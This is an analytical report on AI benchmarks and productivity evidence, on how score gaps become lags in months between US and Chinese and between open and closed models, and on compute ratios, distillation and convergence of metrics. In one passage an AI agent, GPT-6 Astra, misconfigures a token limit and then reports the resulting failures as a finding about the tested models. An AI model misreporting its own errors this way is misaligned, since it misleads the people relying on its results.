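Epoch's average can also understate progress, because Epoch removes a task once a model does it well enough. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks this way, the average could stay at 65% while models take over more of the work. The number of tasks removed would then be a better measure of progress.

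GDPx scores rose quickly in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% at launch, and by the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. Astra's lead over Fable is equivalent to about six tasks. The scores include tasks that the models' safeguards blocked in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI do what people intend). Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out these three domains and gives partial credit in law and finance. Refusals should count when measuring what a customer can get done, but not when measuring what the model is able to do.

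### Why a high score may not save much work

Tests usually give a model everything it needs in one message, and the model delivers one result. Brand and Burnham point out that people doing real work often have to go back and forth with someone to find out what they want, and must also keep their company's policies and strategy in mind. GDPval and the RLI leave out most of this. Brand and Burnham also examined APEX-Agents, which adds irrelevant files that a model has to search through, but its tasks are still separate from any real business.

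Models also do worse when a task requires judgement. In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, and 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. One Useful Thing describes a similar problem with Fable 5.2, which built an accurate but dull website from the syllabus of a famously difficult literature course. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but noticed none of them itself.

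Someone therefore has to check the work, which takes time. If a person needs H hours to do a job and c hours to instruct a model and check its result, and the model succeeds with probability p, then delegating takes on average

c + (1 − p) × H

hours, assuming the person starts again after a failure. This saves time only if c is less than p × H. For a typical 11.5-hour RLI project and a 15.8% success rate, instructing and checking would have to take less than 1.8 hours. A person who knew which projects the model was good at could save much more by delegating only those. Scale Labs found that early successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Correcting a nearly finished result may also take far less time than starting again.

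If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950, including the cost of failed attempts, compared with the average freelance price of $633. Actual spending was probably lower, but the RLI's success rate does not account for spending.

### More code, but not many more releases

Software development provides the best evidence of what happens when people use AI at work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at large companies. An AI tool that suggested code completions increased the number of tasks developers finished by 26%. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

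More recent tools have larger effects on coding activity. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers before and after adopting AI tools with similar developers who had not adopted them (a matched event study). Autocomplete tools raised commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Yet projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. For the newest tools alone, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

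Demirer and colleagues suggest that the steps people still do, such as reviewing code, limit the gains. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes a third of the time needed to release software. If developers write code 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls by about 21%, so they can release 27% more software. Even if writing code took no time at all, they could release only 50% more. Any step that stays slow limits the gains in the same way.

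Developers in the study chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because they were about to take on more work, which would make the tools' effect look larger than it was. Counting releases also ignores their size and quality, so a 30% increase would understate the gain if developers used AI to put more into each release.

### Signs that the gap is closing

On the RLI, the clearest sign of progress would be a higher success rate under unchanged test conditions, with people still judging the results. The cost of the work should fall too. Mazeika and colleagues measure this with "autoflation", the percentage fall in the projects' total cost if each is done by the cheapest method that completes it. Suppose nine projects cost $200 each and a tenth costs $4,200, for a total of $6,000. An AI that completes two of the $200 projects for $100 each automates 20% of the projects but saves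 only about 3% of the cost. Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts and checking.

One sign that higher test scores carry over to paid work would be Epoch's staff handing more tasks to AI and spending less time correcting the results. Another would be software releases growing almost as fast as commits, without an increase in faults.

The benchmarks would still miss some gains, because their tasks were designed for people. A client who once paid for one logo might instead generate a hundred drafts and choose the best. A software team might rewrite its tests so that most changes no longer need a person to review them. The GitHub data would include some of these new ways of working, but their effect could not be separated from that of the tools. Measuring that effect would require comparing teams that reorganise their work around AI with similar teams that only add the tools, long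 enough for any gains from reorganising to appear.

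## Turning a score gap into a lead in months

The gap between two models' scores is measured in the test's own units, such as ECI points, Elo points or a percentage of projects. Governments and companies usually want the gap in months, because they need to know how long they have to prepare before a rival, or anyone who can download an open-weight model, has the same ability. Published estimates of how far China trailed the United States in 2026 range from under two months to eight. Much of the spread comes from how analysts define the lag and which tests they use.

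### Two distances on one chart

Imagine a chart with the date along the bottom and the score up the side, and one rising line each for the leader and the follower. The vertical distance between the lines on a given date is the score gap. The horizontal distance is the lag, or how long ago the leader had the score that the follower has now. If the leader improves at a steady rate,

lag in months = 12 × score gap ÷ leader's gain in points per year

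The formula uses the leader's speed because it measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present score. The follower's speed determines how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. They are equal if both scores rise at the same rate, and the forward-looking gap is longer if the follower is slower.

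The post's main example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Fitting lines to both countries' best models gives a backward-looking gap of about 6 months. To get a forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended the Chinese line until it reached the estimated ECI score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. The line reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the release, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Unlike the backward-looking gap, which is measured, this one is a forecast that assumes the trend will hold.

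A score gap can also widen while the lag stays the same. A seven-month lag is 3.5 ECI points when the frontier gains 6 points a year, as it did before reasoning models, and about 8 points when it gains 14. An analyst who tracked only the points would conclude that the follower was falling further behind.

### Why Epoch's 8 points became four months

Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on the ECI. At 14 points a year, the formula gives

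12 × 8 ÷ 14 ≈ 7 months

but Epoch AI reports a lag of four months. Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day in the period, Epoch compares the best open model with the models that previously led the index. Because the scores are uncertain, it does this on many resampled versions of the data. If the open model comes out ahead of a former leader in at least 5% of them, Epoch treats it as having caught up with that leader.

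This rule is generous because an open model that scores below an old leader in 94 of 100 resamples still counts as its equal. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the old leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

The frontier's shape probably explains the remaining month. The formula assumes a smooth line, but the frontier rises in steps, each time a developer releases a better model. Epoch starts counting at the release of the next better closed model, usually later than a smooth line would have passed the same score, so its lag is a little shorter than the formula's.

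The lag of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, depends heavily on the rule. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so the strict lag on K2.6's release day was five months. If K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of resamples, the lag would be measured from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, and would be 4.3 months. If K2.6 also matched GPT-5.2 Pro by the same rule, the lag would be measured from the next better models, released on 5 February, and would be 2.4 months. The three closed-model scores used in these comparisons span less than 3 points.

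A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. K2.6's strict lag was five months at launch and more than six by 28 May. Many lags are measured on the follower's launch day, when they are shortest. Epoch avoids this by averaging the lag over every day in the period.

Six months is the better central estimate of how long ago closed models had the same ability, and four months is closer to a lower bound. The 90% range for the score gap is 7 to 11 points, or roughly six to nine months at 14 points a year.

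### The same index applied to countries

For the United States and China, Epoch AI uses a different rule that treats two models as equal if their scores are within 1 ECI point. The seven-month average covers 2023 to December 2025, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months in that period. The longest lag came first, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024.

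The lag later shortened but had grown again by the end of the period. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April. On Epoch's 2026 scores, Kimi K2.5 passed it on release on 27 January 2026, more than nine months after o3 came out.

Over nearly the same period, January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch found that open models trailed closed ones by only three months. This lag can be shorter than the seven-month gap between countries, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, because the open-weight group also includes American models. Meta's Llama models, for example, were among the strongest open models early in the period. If Epoch also used its 5% rule for this estimate, the rule would have shortened the lag further. Subtracting one figure from the other would therefore be misleading.

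### What Stanford's 2.7% means

On the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the gap as 39 points, or 2.7%. Stanford HAI does not state a formula, but the percentage fits division by the lower rating, since 39 ÷ 1,464 rounds to 2.7% and 39 ÷ 1,503 rounds to 2.6%. Its figures for other pairs of models also fit, except for one of the two it gives for the 49-point gap between open and closed models in March 2026. The report's main text gives that gap as 3.4%, which fits division by the lower rating, but its highlights give 3.3%, which fits division by the higher one.

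A larger problem is the arbitrary zero point of Elo ratings. If Arena added or subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the percentage would change but the expected win rate would not:

| American rating | Chinese rating | Gap as a percentage | Expected American win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 55.6% |

Some press coverage also changed the unit. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) describes the American lead as "less than three percentage points", which could make readers think that American models answer about 3% more questions correctly.

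The American lead has narrowed since 2023. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead means winning about 85% of votes, compared with 56% for the lead in March 2026. But the gap was smallest in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 5 points. The American lead in March 2026 was nearly eight times as large, so "effectively closed" describes early 2025 better.

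The same ratings also give a rough lag. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is

39 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 5 months

This estimate uses only two dates and assumes that ratings a year apart are comparable, so it could easily be off by a month or two. The five-month lag is still well within the range of lags that Epoch found on the ECI, and it describes the same result as the 2.7% gap.

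Arena ratings have other weaknesses as a measure of national standing. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, argue that developers may be able to test or swap model variants outside the public record. They also found that training on more Arena-style data improves results on Arena-based tests. A high rating may therefore partly reflect adaptation to Arena.

### Eight months or two for the same model

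CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

CAISI's method resembles the ECI but works with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Its formula also has no slopes, so it treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It converts the results to a scale like Elo, on which a 200-point gain roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

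DeepSeek's model matched Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks and fell well behind it on others:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| FrontierScience (expert science) | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (coding, not public) | 60% | 44% |
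| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 63% | 46% |

One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model for well-known public tests. The two coding benchmarks support this, because DeepSeek trails by 5 points on the public one and by 16 on PortBench, the private one. But PortBench also tests a different skill, rewriting a whole tool in another programming language, and the model may be worse at that kind of work. CAISI's choice of domains also affects the gap. Abstract reasoning carried a fifth of the weight and consisted of a single benchmark, on which DeepSeek had its largest deficit. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look worse.

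The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions the result, suggesting that CAISI probably has a political agenda and contrasting the widening gap on CAISI's chart with independent measurements in which the gap has stayed roughly constant. That contrast may depend partly on whether the gap is measured in score or in months. CAISI writes that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, and a steady lag like this produces a growing score gap if progress speeds up. The size of the lag is still in dispute, because CAISI's eight months is longer than most other estimates for 2026.

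In July, the estimates of Kimi K3's lag differed even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that it trailed American models by 1.2 to 1.6 months. On a preliminary ECI score that scaling01 calculated from the benchmarks then available, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The ends of each range come from the release dates of the American models that scored just above and just below K3.

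The main reason is probably that the two indices contain different tests. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. K3 did worse on FrontierMath, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. From the usual relationship between the two indices, scaling01 predicted an ECI of about 158, but K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. The shortfall equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, though the prediction is near the top of that range.

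### The lag in hacking ability

The lag between open and closed models is a warning period for dangerous abilities. Companies can monitor how customers use a closed model and add safeguards, but they lose that control once anyone can download a model with the same ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK institute AISI, reports that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly to closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If AI's cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can.

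The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run, so an attacker may afford many more attempts with them. Open models may therefore lag by less in what an attacker with a limited budget can do than in peak ability.

In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the leading American models. In the 32-step exercise The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the exercise in one of ten attempts.

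The institutes do not give a lag in months in their written findings, but earlier results on the same exercise allow a rough estimate. K3's average is between those of Claude Opus 4.6 (16 steps), released in February 2026, and the first version of Mythos Preview (22 steps), announced in April, which puts K3 three to five months behind. The score gap is large even though the lag is short because American models improved quickly on this exercise in the first half of 2026.

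K3 did much worse at turning known software flaws into working attacks. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe result, in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. K3's overall cyber score came from this benchmark alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for the gap.

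### Published gaps compared

The lags marked "derived" are calculations from the published scores and are rougher than the others.

| Comparison | Source and measure | Period | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China | Epoch AI, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | Daily lag, scores within 1 point equal | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Open–closed | Epoch AI, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Average lag | 3 months |
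| Open–closed | Epoch AI, ECI | January to May 2026 | Daily lag, 5% rule | 4 months (6 with strict rule) |
| US–China | Stanford HAI, Arena | March 2026 | Difference in ratings | 39 points (derived: 5 months) |
| Open–closed | Stanford HAI, Arena | March 2026 | Difference in ratings | 49 points (derived: 6 to 7 months) |
| US–China, DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | April 2026 | Closest earlier American model | 8 months |
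| US–China, Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months (2.9 from trend lines) |
| US–China, Kimi K3 | scaling01, preliminary ECI | July 2026 | Nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months (6.1 from trend lines) |
| Open–closed, cyber | AISI, cyber tests | Most of 2025 | Comparable closed models | 6 to 10 months |
| Open–closed, cyber | AISI, cyber tests | 2026 | Comparable closed models | 4 to 7 months |
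| US–China, Kimi K3, cyber | UK AISI and CAISI, The Last Ones | July 2026 | Average steps completed | 17 against 28.5 (derived: 3 to 5 months) |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an older general estimate that open models were four to eight months behind. AISI took it from external data, so it may overlap with other estimates. The figures in the table exclude American models released from September 2026 on, such as GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis has changed its index since July, so K3's current score can't be used to update its lag on the old version.

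### What makes a lag too short or too long

Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and it warns that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable ones. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Those weeks count toward the American lead in what developers can do internally, but not in what customers can use. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but outsiders know little about how often developers in either country do so.

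Tuning for public tests makes followers look closer to the leader than they are. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do. Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or long documents. An analyst can reduce this bias by calculating the lag twice, once with all benchmarks and once without those the follower's developer reported.

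Spending per task can distort the lag in either direction. CAISI limited every model to 1 million weighted tokens per task on its hacking test and on PortBench. This keeps the comparison consistent, but a low limit can hide part of the leader's advantage. A comparison at equal cost can favour the follower instead. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model on price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A government planning for a well-funded adversary should use the lag measured at a high budget, while the lag at equal cost is more useful to a company choosing a model to run at scale.

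The choice of start date can reverse the conclusion. On Arena, the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points in May 2023, 7 points in August 2024 and 49 points in March 2026. The gap has therefore shrunk by almost three-quarters since May 2023 but grown sevenfold since August 2024. Plotting the lag for every date avoids this choice. If an analyst needs one number, an average over a period chosen before looking at the results is harder to manipulate than a comparison of two dates.

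## How much capability a compute advantage buys, and for how long

Analysts can also estimate the lag by calculating how far behind a follower should be, given how much less compute it has. For China, this gives about a year, nearly twice the lag that most analysts measure. Either the calculation is inaccurate, or Chinese developers have ways of making up for the chips they lack.

### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

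Suppose a leader has r times as much effective compute as a follower, and effective compute grows by a factor of g a year for both. The follower will have as much as the leader has now once its own compute has grown r-fold. That takes L years, where g^L = r, so

lag in years = ln(r) ÷ ln(g)

On the Institute for Progress estimate, the leading American labs have about 16 times the compute of the leading Chinese ones. If physical training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the lag is

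ln(16) ÷ ln(15) = 2.77 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 1.02 years

or about 12 months. Faster growth shortens the lag, because the follower needs less time to multiply its compute by 16:

| Yearly growth of physical compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth of effective compute | Lag from a 16-fold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | none | 5x | 21 months |
| 2.5x | 3x | 7.5x | 17 months |
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 12 months |
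| 5x | 6x | 30x | 10 months |
| 5x | 50x | 250x | 6 months |

The 2.5x row uses the growth rate of AI chip sales instead of the growth rate of the largest training runs. The 50x row uses the top of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, which few researchers would defend as a central estimate.

The formula assumes that the ratio stays constant and that both sides have equally good algorithms and data. It also assumes that they put the same share of their compute into their best models, and that effective compute alone determines capability. These assumptions often fail for individual models. The nearly ninetyfold difference in training compute between Grok 3 and DeepSeek's R1 would imply a lag of about 20 months, but their ECI scores are almost the same. The formula works better for averages over many models.

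Doubling or halving the ratio changes the lag by only 3 months, which at the frontier's recent pace is worth about 3.6 ECI points. Choosing the wrong kind of ratio can cause a larger error. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research on AI risk, reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, which would imply a lag of 17 months. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China just over 14%, a ratio of about 5, which would imply a lag of 7 months. But production figures leave out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent, and national totals include chips that run search engines and advertising. The ratio between the leading labs is the best of the three for comparing their best models.

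### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, uses the 16-fold ratio and the past relationship between compute and capability to estimate that China should be about 13 months behind. In the formula above, this corresponds to effective compute growing about 13-fold a year. 80,000 Hours puts the actual gap at about six and a half months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation. ChinaTalk explains that it calibrated its estimate partly on experiments in which DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models, and that other estimates are similar but vary a lot.

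80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Quadrupling the follower's compute would cut the compute ratio from 16 to 4. That would halve the lag, because the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio and 4 is the square root of 16.

The predicted lag of 13 months is much less certain than the measured lag of seven. If effective compute grows between 7.5-fold and 30-fold a year, the predicted lag is 10 to 17 months, which leaves 3 to 10 months to explain. The measured lag may also be too short. ChinaTalk adds two months because it thinks American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese companies do. If the true lag is closer to nine months, distillation and everything else that helps followers would have to explain only four of the predicted 13 months, equivalent to about 2.3 times as many chips.

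Catch-up rates of algorithmic progress (16-fold to 60-fold a year) already include the benefits of copying and distillation, so they can't be used to find out whether those benefits exist. Using them instead of the 3-fold rate gives a predicted lag of 6 to 8 months, which matches the measured one but doesn't resolve the puzzle.

### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. In the debate about China, it usually means that a developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and any reasoning it can get, and trains its own model to imitate them.

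This saves compute because the teacher's developer has already paid for the search. During reinforcement learning a model may make many failed attempts at a problem for each useful one, whereas the follower trains mostly on the useful ones. The training itself is cheap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. Using the formula for pre-training, training a model of the size of DeepSeek's V3 on them would take

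6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^11 ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

which is less than 1% of V3's own pre-training run. The follower also doesn't need chips to generate the data, since the teacher runs on American hardware, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. It says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. If each exchange was about 10,000 tokens, as Epoch assumed for MiniMax, the total is 1.5 trillion tokens, or a tenth of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and the count isn't enough to tell how much of the material was useful.

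### How much distillation is worth

DeepSeek's experiments are the most direct evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, one small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. How much of the teacher's ability survives depends on the student's size and on the test:

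| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost nearly two-thirds of it on AIME. On GPQA, Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed by several times, rather than by the orders of magnitude that the MATH result alone would suggest.

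Evidence across many tests is weaker. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with about a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. People voting on answers preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on tests of factual recall. Epoch's Anson Ho concludes from such cases that distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold but does not make up for a tenfold disadvantage. This agrees with the Institute for Progress estimate of a fourfold saving, but both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so they are not independent.

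Some people who train models think the effect is smaller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On this view, developers distil mainly because it is much cheaper than paying human experts, and China has plenty of experts who could write the data instead. If Chinese labs lost access to American models, they would have to spend more money and time, but they could recover.

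Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, considers most distillation routine, such as using a model to clean up existing data, and thinks the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed effects. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that distilled data can also interact badly with the rest of a training run, so the new model doesn't always improve.

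Distillation may help most with coding agents, because their work is easy to copy and check. When Claude writes software, it edits files and runs tests on the programmer's own machine, so its actions stay visible even if Anthropic hides its reasoning. A follower can train on those actions and then run its own reinforcement learning, using the tests to check the results. ChinaTalk notes that MiniMax, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, concentrated on coding agents.

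American companies have since made distillation harder, which offers a rough test of its value. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation is worth six months, China's lag should grow over the next few rounds of training. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag might grow from 3–6 months to as much as nine. But the US government had also tightened the rules on renting chips abroad, and either change could explain a longer lag. Comparing domains would help to separate the two effects. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical ability better than its coding ability, so if the new defences are responsible, the lag should grow more in mathematics.

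Even successful defences against distillation may work slowly. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer's model.

### Copying ideas and inventing new ones

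Followers can also save compute by learning which methods work. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about 10% of it went to final training runs. A company that knew exactly what to do could in principle skip the other 90%, which would cancel a tenfold compute disadvantage. In practice followers can't skip most of it, since MiniMax and Z.ai also spent most of their R&D compute on experiments.

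Copying can still be quick. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it. The copy scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the original. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But Epoch AI points out that leaders can also learn from followers, by reading their papers and downloading their open models. If both sides gain equally, the ratio of their effective compute doesn't change.

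Followers may also invent better methods themselves. DeepSeek has published several that save compute. Kyle Chan cited such work in written testimony to a congressional committee as evidence that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute will out-invent the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with a lot of compute.

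Labs that wait can also pay less for data and training environments. ChinaTalk describes how the leading labs pay a premium for new datasets and for environments in which models practise tasks, and how suppliers often sell these more widely months later at a much lower price.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, purchased environments, espionage and smuggled chips. The 16-fold ratio already includes rented chips, so analysts who combine this division with the lag formula should not count those chips again as a reason for the short lag.

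### Whether the gap closes by itself

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) considers a follower whose effective compute falls further behind the leader's every year. The follower always spends $1,000 on training, while the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year), so the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

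Using the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the difference in prediction error after t years is

gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

where C₀ is the compute that both start with and A is a constant. The gap is zero at the start. It peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years the leader spends about 340,000 times as much, but the gap is only 0.09. Both errors are approaching the same minimum, and the leader has little left to gain. With an older estimate of the scaling law, in which error falls more slowly with compute, the peak comes after about ten years.

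The evidence on real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models in a fixed price range had come close to the best models at any price. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

### Meek and mighty metrics

Prediction error has a minimum, but many of the things people care about have no obvious limit. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out when the convergence result still holds. They treat a metric as a function P that gives performance for each amount of effective compute C, and require it to be smooth and never to fall as compute grows. The metric is meek if, for every pair of growth rates b > a > 1 and every starting amount C₀,

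P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

On some metrics, a faster-growing budget gives no lasting advantage. Any other metric that meets the basic requirements is called mighty, and on it the gap may grow forever or settle at a constant size.

Any metric with an upper limit, such as a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, is meek, meaning that the gap between two developers' scores shrinks towards zero. As both developers' compute grows without bound, their scores rise towards the same limit.

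A metric that has no limit and grows regularly enough is meek exactly when P(C) ÷ log log C tends to zero, where log log C is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The threshold is log log C because the gap between the two developers' values of it approaches a constant instead of zero. The logarithms of their compute are t × ln(b) + ln(C₀) and t × ln(a) + ln(C₀), which move further apart every year, but their ratio approaches ln(b) ÷ ln(a). Taking a second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, which therefore also approaches a constant. With growth rates of 11.4 and 3.8, the constant is about 0.6.

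Few useful metrics grow as slowly as ln(ln(C)), which increases by only about 0.4 when compute C rises from 10^20 to 10^30 FLOP. In practice, a metric is mighty if it has no upper limit and keeps rising noticeably with compute.

### The same ability on two metrics

Fogelson and colleagues show that a single ability often has both a meek and a mighty metric. Games are the simplest case. Suppose a player's strength is γ, and player 1 beats player 2 with probability γ₁ ÷ (γ₁ + γ₂). If a human champion has a strength of 1, a low-compute chess program 1,000 and a high-compute one 1,000,000, the programs beat the champion 99.9% and 99.9999% of the time. Those rates are nearly the same, yet the high-compute program beats the low-compute one in 99.9% of their games. Win rate against a fixed opponent is therefore meek, while strength is mighty as long as more compute keeps raising it. In some board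 games, ratings level off as programs approach perfect play.

Success rate and time horizon are related in the same way. If a task takes n steps and a model fails each step independently with probability ε, the number of steps it can complete with probability q is

n ≈ −ln(q) ÷ ε

A model that fails 1% of steps can finish a 69-step task half the time. One that fails 0.1% can finish a 693-step task half the time. Their success rates per step differ by less than one percentage point, but the second model's horizon is ten times as long.

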